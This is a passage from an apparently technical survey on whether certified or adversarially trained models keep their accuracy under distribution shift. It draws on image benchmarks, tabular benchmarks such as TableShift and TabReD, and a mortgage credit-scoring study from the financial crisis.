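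## Do models with stronger certificates do better on shifted data in experiments?

Without assumptions about outcomes, a certificate guarantees nothing about accuracy on a new population. Certified models may still tend to be more accurate there, but only experiments can show this. The most direct test is in CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues compared image networks trained with standard, adversarial and certified methods. They measured how much of its accuracy each network kept on images with noise, blur, stripes and other defects absent from the training images.

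### Certified networks on corrupted images

The networks all had the same seven-layer design. Six of the training methods were certified, all of them based on interval bound propagation, and two were adversarial (PGD and a newer method called EDAC). Mao and colleagues used two radii per dataset, 0.1 and 0.3 for the MNIST digits and 2/255 and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested the digit networks on MNIST-C, a set of 15 corruptions that leave the digit readable. The score for each corruption was

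$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on ordinary images}},$$

so a network that falls from 99% to 80% has a retained share of 0.81.

On the digits, certified training gave a larger retained share than standard training on every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training did well on images reduced to their outlines, while adversarial training did better on images with a stripe. On the photographs, certified and adversarial training similarly helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than standard training when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed. The benefit may be less consistent than these results suggest, because Mao and colleagues also write that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens the result, depending on the corruption.

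Among the certified networks, those with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images. Mao and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two rankings. The radius made little difference either, with a few exceptions. (For the MNIST radius of 0.1 they trained the networks at 0.2, so the networks for the two radii were more alike than the labels suggest.)

The retained share can be misleading when networks differ in ordinary accuracy. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a retained share of 1, because the corruptions don't change any labels. On MNIST this hardly matters, since every network has an ordinary accuracy between 98.4% and 99.6%. On CIFAR-10, standard training reaches 91.27%, while the best certified network for the 8/255 radius reaches 54.28%. Even if that certified network lost no accuracy on the corrupted images, a standard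 network with a retained share of 0.6 would be slightly more accurate on them.

### Why the rankings did not match

Certified training can help even if certified accuracy does not predict which certified network will do best. The benefit appears in comparisons with standard networks, which behave very differently from certified ones near each image. On MNIST, the certified networks are almost the same as each other. At a radius of 0.1, their certified accuracies range from 98.21% to 98.52%, a difference of 31 images in 10,000. All six networks certify 9,743 of the images and none certifies another 93, so their ranking depends on the remaining 164. When Mao and colleagues averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, two of the methods swapped places. With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could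 easily have missed a moderate link.

The certified accuracies are further apart on CIFAR-10, but the ranking there depends on the verifier. The table shows the six certified networks at a radius of 2/255. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB, a verifier that combines linear relaxations with case splitting, for their main results.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy (interval bounds) | Certified accuracy (MN-BaB) |
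|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% |

The two verifiers rank the networks in exactly opposite orders. Accuracy on corrupted images doesn't depend on the verifier, so a positive rank correlation with one verifier's certified accuracies would mean an equally large negative correlation with the other's. The MN-BaB figures are much closer to the true share of images that each network classifies stably and correctly, but they also closely track ordinary accuracy. A positive correlation with them might therefore show only that networks with higher ordinary accuracy are also more accurate on corrupted images.

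The adversarially trained networks are another reason to doubt that the certificates themselves matter. Their certified accuracy was about zero, yet they also did better than standard networks on blurred and noisy images. The benefit seems to come from training against small input changes, whether or not the resulting network can be certified. Mao and colleagues add that certified training often constrains a network more than ordinary corruptions require.

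They suggest that both kinds of training help mainly very close to each image, and that changes in brightness and contrast move images farther than that. But distance alone can't explain the pattern. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves an image about as far, in Euclidean distance, as adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The direction of the change may matter more. Suppose part of a network's score is the average of an image's 784 pixels. Brightening raises this average by 0.1, while the noise typically changes it by only $0.1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.004, because the noise in different pixels mostly cancels out.

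### How well certificates carry over to new domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether certificates remain as large on an unseen style of image. Their main dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same types of object. They trained networks on three of the styles, applied randomized smoothing, and computed certified accuracy on the fourth. The average certified radius for changes in pixel values was only about 6% smaller in the unseen style.

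Alhamoud and colleagues also trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. The drop in certified accuracy was four times as large as on PACS.

The visual difference between the new images and the training images poorly predicted the drop in certified robustness. Photographs were the style least like the others by a standard measure of visual similarity. But when models were trained on the other styles and tested on photographs, their average certified radius against moving the image sideways or up and down was larger on the photographs than on the training styles.

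These averages cover only correctly classified images, so they can stay the same while a network makes more mistakes. On PACS, unsmoothed networks with standard training lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy in the unseen style. The published curves of certified accuracy also use the best noise level for each radius, so a user who must choose one noise level would get lower certified accuracy at some radii. Switching to a more powerful type of network raised certified accuracy in both the familiar and the unseen styles, so the choice of network could also make certified accuracy and performance under shift rise together without one causing the other.

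### Robustness to attacks and accuracy under shift

Much larger studies have measured robustness using attacks. They are only indirect evidence about certificates, because a network can resist every known attack without having any certificates. But they show how training against small changes affects accuracy on new data.

Alhamoud and colleagues compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training, PGD and the stronger TRADES. The table gives accuracy without any attack, first on new images from the training domains and then on the unseen domain.

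| Unseen domain (dataset) | Standard | PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another style (PACS) | 94.7% → 80.2% | 92.8% → 75.3% | 91.2% → 72.3% |
| Another style (OfficeHome) | 77.1% → 58.9% | 72.0% → 52.2% | 69.1% → 48.5% |
| Another photo collection (VLCS) | 84.3% → 74.6% | 79.7% → 69.2% | 78.6% → 69.4% |
| Another wildlife camera (TerraIncognita) | 86.7% → 44.1% | 71.6% → 27.5% | 69.8% → 25.3% |
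| Another hospital (Camelyon17) | 97.5% → 93.6% | 95.3% → 91.4% | 93.6% → 90.5% |

Standard training gave the highest accuracy in every unseen domain, although on the hospital images the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. On PACS, PGD training raised accuracy under attack in the unseen style from less than 1% to 57%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy there by five points and widened the shift gap from about 14 points to about 18.

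Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, examined this pattern in 706 models that resist attacks. The shifts included 15 corruptions at five severity levels and several independently collected image sets. They measured each model's accuracy with and without an attack, on both ordinary and shifted images, and fitted a straight line to each pairing.

| On ordinary images | On shifted images | Strength of the link |
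|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Strong for most shifts ($R^2$ above 0.9) |
| Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack | Strong for most shifts ($R^2$ above 0.9) |
| Accuracy under attack | Accuracy | None evident on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |
| Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | None evident on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line explains. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A lender that hopes robustness will keep its model accurate in a recession is relying on a link between accuracy under attack and accuracy on shifted data, but that link is absent or weak in these experiments.

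Two of the CIFAR-10 models show how this can happen. DDPM is slightly more accurate than DyART under attack on ordinary images (66.2% against 64.7%) and remains more accurate under attack on shifted images (42.7% against 39.6%). But without an attack, DyART is more accurate on both ordinary images (93.6% against 88.7%) and shifted ones (77.2% against 70.6%). CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, is an extreme case. It reaches 83.5% on shifted images but only 1% under attack, even on ordinary images. The model that does best under attack on ordinary images reaches 76.0% on shifted ones.

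Models can lose much of their robustness under a shift even when robustness before and after the shift is strongly correlated. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under attack on ordinary images. Its predicted accuracy under attack was 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robustness on ordinary images correspond to only about one extra point on foggy ones.

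### Comparing models of equal ordinary accuracy

Since ordinary accuracy affects both robustness and accuracy under shift, a fair test has to adjust for it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 ImageNet models. They first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on shifted images from its ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

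$$\rho(F)=\text{shifted accuracy}-\beta(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

If standard models with 70% accuracy on ordinary images usually reach 58% on the shifted images, a model that scores 70% on the ordinary images and 61% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of three points.

One of the shifts Taori and colleagues tested was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original test set with new photographs. Among standard models, accuracy on the original test set explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. For the other models, which had robustness training or extra data, they compared effective robustness under attack with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05, so models that resisted attacks unusually well were no more likely to do better than expected on the new photographs.

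Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted image datasets. For each pair, they predicted shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and they found almost no relationship between the prediction error and a network's robustness to attacks. Ordinary accuracy was the best single predictor that needed no shifted data, and accuracy on a different shifted dataset was even better.

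In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy had very different accuracies on the shifted images for some pairs of datasets, and for others the two accuracies were hardly related. Differences in robustness could therefore explain some of the variation that ordinary accuracy did not. But Wenzel and colleagues varied only the network design, the data augmentation and the amount of training data. They did not use adversarial training, so their networks may have covered only a narrow range of robustness. Taori and colleagues' study is more informative about the effect of robustness because it included adversarially trained models.

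### How robust training can increase reliance on spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a reason why training against small changes can make a model worse under shift. They distinguish core features, which determine the outcome, from spurious features, which merely go along with the core features in the training data. For a linear model with weights $\theta$, a change of size $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can move the prediction by at most

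$$\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Robust training therefore favours weights with a small $\ell_q$ norm, and a model can often get one by spreading its weight over more features.

Suppose the debt-to-income ratio determines an applicant's risk and, in the old population, card utilisation always equals that ratio. One model gives the debt ratio a weight of 1 and ignores utilisation, and another gives each a weight of ½. They make identical predictions for the old population. The table shows the largest change in each model's prediction when $\epsilon$ is 10 points. In the last column, the lender has rescaled utilisation to cover a range three times as wide, so a weight of 1/6 has the same effect as ½ did before.

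| Norm | Debt ratio only | Both features | Both features, utilisation rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 10 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the model with both features has certified radii 41% larger than those of the model that uses only the debt ratio, even without rescaling. If a recession raises everyone's debt ratio by 20 points and leaves utilisation unchanged, the debt-ratio model raises its risk score by 20 points, as it should, but the model with both features raises it by only 10. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using the spurious feature doesn't increase the certified radii unless that feature has a larger scale, because an attacker can change both features by the full amount at the same time.

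Moayeri and colleagues proved a formula for the worst-case loss of linear models on normally distributed data and solved it numerically for an example with two core and three spurious features. A larger attack budget increased the weight on the spurious features under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, but under $\ell_\infty$ it did so only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the spurious correlations no longer held, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models that used only the core ones. The argument also applies to certified training, at least for linear models, because their worst-case loss has an exact formula and minimising the loss under the strongest attack is therefore the same as minimising a provable bound.

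Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks, using twenty adversarially trained ImageNet models, ten for each of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. These models kept a smaller share of their ordinary accuracy than standard models did on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. All models kept roughly the same share on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, which affect object and background alike.

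ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle, so its results can't prove that backgrounds caused the lower accuracy. Another test isolates the effect of backgrounds by pasting objects onto new ones, either from the same category or from a random one. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than standard models did, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did. One $\ell_2$ model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard network of the same design. In a third test, the models had to tell land birds from water birds after training on pictures in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. Mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy more in all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the $\ell_\infty$ models than in the corresponding standard models.

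The evidence for this mechanism is therefore fairly strong for $\ell_2$ training and mixed for $\ell_\infty$. The certified networks in CTBENCH used $\ell_\infty$, and none of these background tests included certified training.

### Shifts for which robustness is a useful proxy

Robustness to attacks is a reasonable guide to accuracy under some shifts. Wenzel and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with accuracy on synthetic corruptions, and they recommend it to anyone who cares about such corruptions. But they didn't adjust this correlation for ordinary accuracy. They also found that a single underlying factor explained most of the variation in ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and accuracy on corrupted images, so part of the correlation may arise because better networks do better on all three. Mao and colleagues' comparison on MNIST is better evidence because the robust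 and standard networks there have nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested whether models correctly classify a video frame and all the nearly identical frames around it. On two datasets, adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 points higher on this test than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But they still scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than comparable models without the training, because their ordinary accuracy was lower.

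Robust training can also raise accuracy on shifted data. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted from its accuracy on unshifted images, and 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without robust training. Alhamoud and colleagues found the opposite on the styles in PACS, so the effect depends on the model and the data even when the shift is in artistic style.

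Adversarial training may also make performance under shift easier to predict. Among the adversarially trained models of Li and colleagues, ordinary accuracy explains about 80% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, compared with almost none among standard models in an earlier study. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to standard models varying widely in how much noise affects them. A user could then choose between adversarially trained models by their ordinary accuracy, without comparing their robustness.

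### From images to tables

No published study seems to have tested whether models with larger certified radii are more accurate on shifted tabular data. The image results can suggest what to expect, but they don't cover concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. In the image tests, the correct label stays the same whether the picture is a corrupted digit or a chair photographed in an unusual place. Concept shift is the change that matters most in lending, and a recession can cause it.

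Shifts in tabular data may also be more like a change in brightness than like noise. Typing errors in different columns are mostly unrelated and can partly cancel out in a score. A recession can lower incomes and raise debts, card balances and late payments at the same time, all of which push the score in one direction. On images, certified training was weakest when the whole picture changed together. We don't know whether the same holds for tables, but the image result is a reason not to assume that the benefits seen for noise and blur will carry over to an economic downturn.

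For tabular data, the choice of perturbation set could matter even more than it does for images. Horváth and colleagues showed with smoothed stump models that a certificate that keeps categorical features fixed favours models that rely on them. Moayeri and colleagues' argument implies that a model that relied on the sales channel, for example, would do badly if the link between sales channel and default changed. Image experiments can't test this because pixels have no categories.

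The networks in these studies also differ from the tree ensembles that lenders often use. Certified training makes a network smoother around each image, but a tree's score still jumps at every threshold after robust training, so a benefit from smoothness might not appear in trees.

LendingClub's data would allow a direct test. A researcher could train many tree ensembles on 2013 loans, compute their certified accuracy for stated errors in each column, and measure their accuracy on 2016 loans. The researcher would then follow Wenzel and colleagues in predicting 2016 accuracy from ordinary accuracy on held-out 2013 loans, and check whether certified accuracy explains any of the remaining error. Exact verification would prevent differences between verifiers from affecting the result. The test would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, whereas CTBENCH has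 six certified networks per radius. It would also need several pairs of years, because 2013 and 2016 provide only one shift.

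## What drives accuracy on tabular data when the population changes?

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, is the broadest study of population changes in tabular data. None of its models had robustness certificates, but its results show what else affects accuracy after a shift.

### Nineteen methods on fifteen tasks

Each TableShift task is a yes-or-no prediction from real data, and the test population differs from the training population. In one task, models train on data from white survey respondents and then predict diabetes in the other respondents. In another, they train on data from about 700 schools and then predict whether pupils at ten other schools will answer a question correctly.

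Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. Three versions of gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and a plain neural network served as baselines, five methods were neural networks for tabular data, and the other ten were meant to handle shift. Some of these ten use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst population close to the training one. Others are designed to perform equally well on several subgroups of the training data, in the hope that this carries over to a new group. The researchers ran 100 tuning trials per method on each task and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy on the training population, as a lender without new outcomes would have to do.

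No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The correlation of 0.81 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy pools all tasks and methods, so part of it reflects that some tasks are easier than others. Under shift, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.1% on unemployment and from 65.1% to 60.5% on hospital readmission. Such differences between tasks are of little help to a lender predicting which of several models for the same loans will do best after a shift.

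Shift gaps also tend to be larger when the frequency of the outcome changes more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Gardner and colleagues report that this change and in-distribution accuracy together explain more than 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy, which seems too high. Repeating the regression with the published accuracies for XGBoost gives 77%, compared with 58% for in-distribution accuracy alone. Measuring variation from zero instead of from the average does give about 99%, but by that measure almost any rough prediction of accuracy looks excellent.

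The researchers found no clear link between the shift gap and their measures of covariate and concept shift. But they measured concept shift by comparing a trained network's responses to old and new rows, without using the new outcomes. If the rows stayed the same and every outcome flipped, this measure would be zero. The lack of a clear link is therefore not evidence that concept shift is unimportant.

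### The finance task

The finance task uses data on home-equity credit lines released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Gardner and colleagues describe the outcome as a payment at least 90 days late within two years of opening the account. They split the borrowers by an outside service's estimate of their risk. The training set had 2,220 borrowers, the in-distribution test set had 278 and the shifted test set had 6,914.

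Eight of the twelve methods tested on this task, including XGBoost, had the same accuracy, 74.5% before the shift and 43.1% after it. They had almost certainly learned to give every borrower the same answer, which would produce these figures because the frequency of the outcome rose from 25.5% to 56.9%. CatBoost fell from 72.7% to 58.2%, and the plain neural network from 73.4% to 53.8%. The benchmark's headline gap of 22.58 points is LightGBM's drop from 64.7% to 42.1%.

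On this task, choosing the model with the higher certified accuracy would mean choosing the wrong one at every radius. The constant model's certified accuracy is always 74.5%, and CatBoost's cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 72.7%, but CatBoost is 15 points more accurate after the shift. Choosing by ordinary accuracy before the shift would also mean choosing the wrong model, though the two models differ there by only five of the 278 borrowers, which may be due to chance. Even CatBoost does poorly after the shift, when always giving the opposite of the constant model's answer would be right 56.9% of the time.

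Constant answers also explain the results on other tasks in which the outcome is rare.

| Task | Frequency of outcome | Accuracy of constant answer | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 25.5% → 56.9% | 74.5% → 43.1% | 74.5% → 43.1% | 72.7% → 58.2% |
| High blood lead in children | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
| Sepsis within six hours | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
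| Public health insurance | 22.4% → 63.6% | 77.6% → 36.4% | 80.5% → 66.1% | 81.4% → 69.0% |
| Pupils' answers | 69.5% → 43.7% | 69.5% → 43.7% | 93.0% → 59.1% | 94.3% → 58.4% |

For blood lead and sepsis, accuracy falls by exactly as much as the outcome's frequency rises. These models hardly use their inputs, so part of the link between shift gaps and outcome frequencies is simple arithmetic.

### What robust methods cost

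Gardner and colleagues conclude that methods designed for shift can narrow the accuracy gap, but by lowering in-distribution accuracy rather than raising out-of-distribution accuracy. In their averages over the ten tasks with several training subgroups, XGBoost's accuracy falls from 85.7% in-distribution to 78.3% out-of-distribution, a gap of 7.4 points. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst subgroup, falls from 83.2% to 79.1%, a gap of 4.1 points.

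However, the average for Group DRO leaves out the task on pupils' answers, which has the largest gap, because training Group DRO on 700 schools was impractical. The next table uses only the nine tasks that all the methods completed.

| Method | Before the shift | After the shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 points |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 80.5% | 4.5 points |
| Plain neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 points |
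| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 points |
| CORAL (aligns subgroups) | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 points |
| IRM (seeks stable relationships) | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 points |

Most of the apparent benefit disappears. Group DRO is about as accurate as the plain network it builds on, while IRM lowers accuracy before the shift by 3.5 points and widens the gap between accuracy before and after it. Methods meant for changes in outcome frequencies do no better. On the insurance task, one of them has 77.6% accuracy before the shift and 36.4% after it, the same as always predicting one outcome.

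These methods guard against small changes in the population, not small changes to individual inputs as certified training does. The method closest to certified training is Wasserstein DRO, which guards against populations reachable by moving cases a limited average distance. TableShift didn't include it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that DRO methods, including Wasserstein DRO, do little against real shifts in tabular data.

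### Gradual change

TableShift's shifts are abrupt, and where several splits were plausible, the researchers chose those with the largest gaps. A lender's population, by contrast, usually changes month by month. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) study this gradual shift with eight large industrial datasets, including one on loan defaults with 696 features. They train models on the earliest cases, tune them on later ones and test them on the latest.

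Many published comparisons of tabular models split the data at random. In loan data, for example, a random split puts loans from the same month in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by learning patterns that last only a few months. Rubachev and colleagues found that splitting by time changed the ranking of methods and reduced XGBoost's lead. Boosted trees and simple neural networks still did best, while many of the more complex designs lost the advantage they have on academic datasets.

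This matters for any study of certificates because certified accuracy on a random split has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy. Suitable data is scarce, though. Of 100 datasets in existing benchmarks, Rubachev and colleagues identified 53 that may contain drift over time, but only 15 came with the dates needed to split them by time.

### Missing variables

A simple formula shows how a missing variable $u$ can produce concept shift. The chance of default for a row $x$ is

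$$P(\text{default}\mid x)=\sum_u P(\text{default}\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x).$$

Suppose applicants with identical feature values default 5% of the time if their employer is stable and 45% if it is about to lay off staff. If 10% of them work for unstable employers, their overall default rate is 9%. If a recession raises that share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 21%, even though the feature values and the default rate for each type of applicant have not changed.

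Zeng and colleagues studied such shifts with US census data on income, moving house and public health insurance. They trained models on one state and tested them on another, across 7,650 pairs. They assume that no model can generalise to a completely unknown population, so they test how well a model adapts when given a few outcomes from the new one. They describe each row in words, use a language model to turn the description into a list of numbers, and train a small neural network on those numbers.

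They then compared 22 algorithms on the pairs of states where the best one won by more than a percentage point. Without further training on the new state, the small network was the best method in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for insurance. After training on 32 cases with known outcomes from the new state, these shares rose to 86%, 86% and 56%. For insurance, this extra training improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs.

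New outcomes thus helped most where the shift did the most damage. Even if a lender needed only 32 outcomes, it would have to wait months or years for them.

### Why limits on input sensitivity do not help

Label shift and concept shift can lower accuracy even though the model's prediction for any given row stays the same, so limiting the model's sensitivity to inputs does not prevent the drop.

For label shift, the loss of accuracy has an exact formula. Let $\pi$ be the default rate, $A$ the share of good borrowers that the model approves, and $D$ the share of defaulters that it declines. Then

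$$\text{accuracy}=(1-\pi)A+\pi D.$$

Under pure label shift, the rows typical of each outcome stay the same, so $A$ and $D$ do too. If the default rate rises to $\pi'$, accuracy falls by

$$(\pi'-\pi)(A-D).$$

When LendingClub's default rate rises from 15.6% to 23.3%, a model that approves 95% of good borrowers and declines 40% of defaulters loses 4.2 points of accuracy. A model that approves everyone has $A=1$ and $D=0$, so it loses 7.7 points. A model with $A=D=0.7$ loses nothing, but it is right only 70% of the time in either year. The formula doesn't include the size of the certified radii. Robust training can increase the accuracy loss if it pushes a model towards approving everyone.

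As an example of concept shift, suppose the mix of applicants stays the same but everyone's chance of default rises by 10 percentage points. Each approval is then 10 points less likely to be right, and each refusal is 10 points more likely to be right. A model that approves 80% of applicants loses 8 points of accuracy on approvals and gains 2 on refusals, so its accuracy falls by 6 points. Again, the applicants' distance from the decision boundary doesn't affect the result.

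In both cases, restoring accuracy may require different decisions on the same rows. If defaults become more common, a lender may need to decline applicants it would previously have approved, no matter how stable those approvals were.

### A mortgage model in the financial crisis

In the single-author preprint *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (October 2026), Tan tested features with a different kind of guarantee on mortgage data from an actual crisis. The data came from Fannie Mae, one of the two large US companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The 24-month default rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010. Tan trained the models on loans from 2004 and 2005, left out 2006 and tested on loans from 2007 to 2009. Each model used data from a loan's first twelve months to predict whether it would fall at least 90 days behind in the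 next 24.

The baseline was an XGBoost model with standard data on the borrower and the loan, plus summaries of the monthly payment record. Tan then added features from a recurrent network, which reads the record month by month and updates a memory. In its basic form, the memory holds two numbers,

$$e_t=\alpha\,e_{t-1}+g(x_t),\qquad m_t=\max\big(m_{t-1},\,g(x_t)\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is a measure of trouble in month $t$, such as how far behind the borrower is, and $g$ is a function that never falls as $x_t$ rises. The first number is a running total in which past months count less over time, at a rate set by $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1), and the second is the value from the worst month.

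If trouble in any month increases, $g(x_t)$ cannot fall. Later steps only multiply it by positive numbers, add to it or take maxima, so $e_t$ and $m_t$ cannot fall either. The network's score never falls as $e_t$ or $m_t$ rises, so a worse payment record can never lower it. This proof of monotonicity holds for every possible record. It covers the learned features but not the whole model, because the baseline's summaries include a measure of volatility with no fixed direction.

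The guarantee is for monotonicity, so it fixes the direction in which a score may move but not how far, and it does not certify a perturbation radius. For example, a score that jumps from 0 to 100 when a payment becomes 30 days late is monotone, yet an error of one day could flip the decision.

Tan measured performance by AUROC, which shows how well the risk score ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. The baseline's AUROC was 0.885 on a random split and 0.857 on the crisis loans, so the ranking stayed fairly accurate even though default rates had risen sevenfold. The learned features did not reliably improve it, although they were as monotone as before. With three measures of trouble, whether the features raised or lowered AUROC on the crisis loans depended on the random seed used in training. With six, they always changed it by at most 0.002.

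Tan then let two published series, the national unemployment rate and the change in house prices, control the memory. In simplified form,

$$e_t=a(z_t)\,e_{t-1}+c(z_t)\,g(x_t),$$

where $z_t$ contains the economic data, $a$ sets how long trouble is remembered and $c$ how much it counts. Suppose a borrower falls two months behind and then catches up, and $g(x)=x$. With $a=0.5$ and $c=1$ in good times, the memory ends at 1. With $a=0.8$ and $c=2$ in a downturn, it ends at 3.2. The proof of monotonicity still works, because $a$ and $c$ are never negative and do not depend on the borrower's record.

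The table shows how much each addition changed the baseline's AUROC. The ranges cover different random seeds.

| Test loans | Addition to the baseline | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, 2007–2009 | learned features without economic data | within 0.002 of zero |
| Fannie Mae, 2007–2009 | economic data as ordinary columns | −0.002 |
| Fannie Mae, 2007–2009 | memory controlled by calendar time | −0.021 and −0.046 |
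| Fannie Mae, 2007–2009 | memory controlled by economic data | +0.015 to +0.021 |
| Freddie Mac, 2007–2009 | memory controlled by economic data | +0.006 to +0.013 |
| Fannie Mae, 2020–2021 | memory controlled by economic data | +0.004 to +0.005 |
| Freddie Mac, 2020–2021 | memory controlled by economic data | +0.001 and +0.002 (not clearly above zero) |

Freddie Mac is the other large buyer of mortgages. Tan set the plan for a replication on its loans before fitting any model to them, and the gain was clearly above zero for all five seeds. The replication gives a better estimate of the effect than the Fannie Mae results, because three of the five Fannie Mae seeds were added later. Both companies' loans went through the same crisis, though, so the replication tests the effect on different borrowers but not in a different recession.

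Adding the two economic series as ordinary columns raised AUROC by 0.017 on a random split but lowered it on the crisis loans. Unemployment ranged from 4.4% to 5.6% in the training data but reached 10% in the crisis, and decision trees cannot extend a trend beyond the values they have seen. The successful version was useful because it responded to this large change in its economic inputs, and a strict limit on its sensitivity to them would have weakened that response.

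Most of the gain came from ranking loans from different periods against each other, and Tan found no clear improvement in ranking loans from the same period. If a model raises all scores for 2007 relative to those for 2009, AUROC on the combined loans can improve even if the order within each year stays the same. For a lender choosing among this month's applicants, such a model mainly helps decide how many to approve. At a hypothetical approval rate of 80% across the combined crisis loans, the model avoided 9 to 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals.

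Tan's results on another dataset show that a test on later data can mislead. The dataset came from a competition run by the lender Home Credit. The competition's score measured how well models ranked borrowers each week, with a penalty for decline over time. Learned features without economic data seemed to improve this score on the latest weeks Tan had. On the competition's hidden weeks, which were later still, they lowered it from 0.209 to 0.137 with one seed and to 0.044 with another.

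### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

The LendingClub and Fannie Mae data contain only approved loans. Nobody knows whether the declined applicants would have repaid, so we can't measure a model's accuracy on everyone who applies.

Suppose a lender approved 70% of its past applicants, and a new model is right about 88% of those it approved. The model's accuracy on all applicants could be anywhere from 61.6%, if it is wrong about every declined applicant, to 91.6%, if it is right about every one. Robustness certificates for the declined applicants don't narrow this range.

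Training a model on approved applicants and then using it on everyone who applies creates a distribution shift. If the old decisions depended only on the recorded columns, approved and declined applicants with identical rows are equally risky, so the shift is a covariate shift. Reweighting can then correct for it, except for rows that the lender always declined. If loan officers also used unrecorded information, the shift includes concept shift. For example, officers may have interviewed applicants with identical rows and approved only the half who seemed reliable. If 5% of the approved half defaulted and 20% of the declined half would have, the data shows a default rate of 5%, but 12.5% of the whole group would default if a model approved them all.

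Changes in lending policy can also look like changes in borrowers. The default rate of 0.4% for mortgages from 2010 may reflect stricter lending as well as a recovering economy, and default rates for approved loans alone are not enough to separate the two effects. A lender can learn how applicants it normally declines would repay by approving a small random sample of them, but it has to accept more defaults.

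### When "default" changes its meaning

A default label is usually a proxy for a borrower's inability to pay. In Tan's study, it means falling 90 days behind within a fixed period, so a borrower who pays off the mortgage early counts as a non-defaulter. A third of the loans in the crisis test were paid off early. Since refinancing also depends on the economy, a model could have improved its score by predicting who would refinance. When Tan removed the loans that ended early, the gain from the economic data rose to between 0.019 and 0.026, so refinancing does not explain the gain.

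During the pandemic, the CARES Act, a 2020 US law, let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments, which changed how companies recorded financial distress. Unemployment reached 14.8%, yet the recorded default rate for loans made in 2020 was 0.68%, lower than the 0.83% to 0.89% for loans from 2015 and 2016. The pandemic results in the table depend on these default labels, and Tan does not assume that the distortion in them went in a particular direction.

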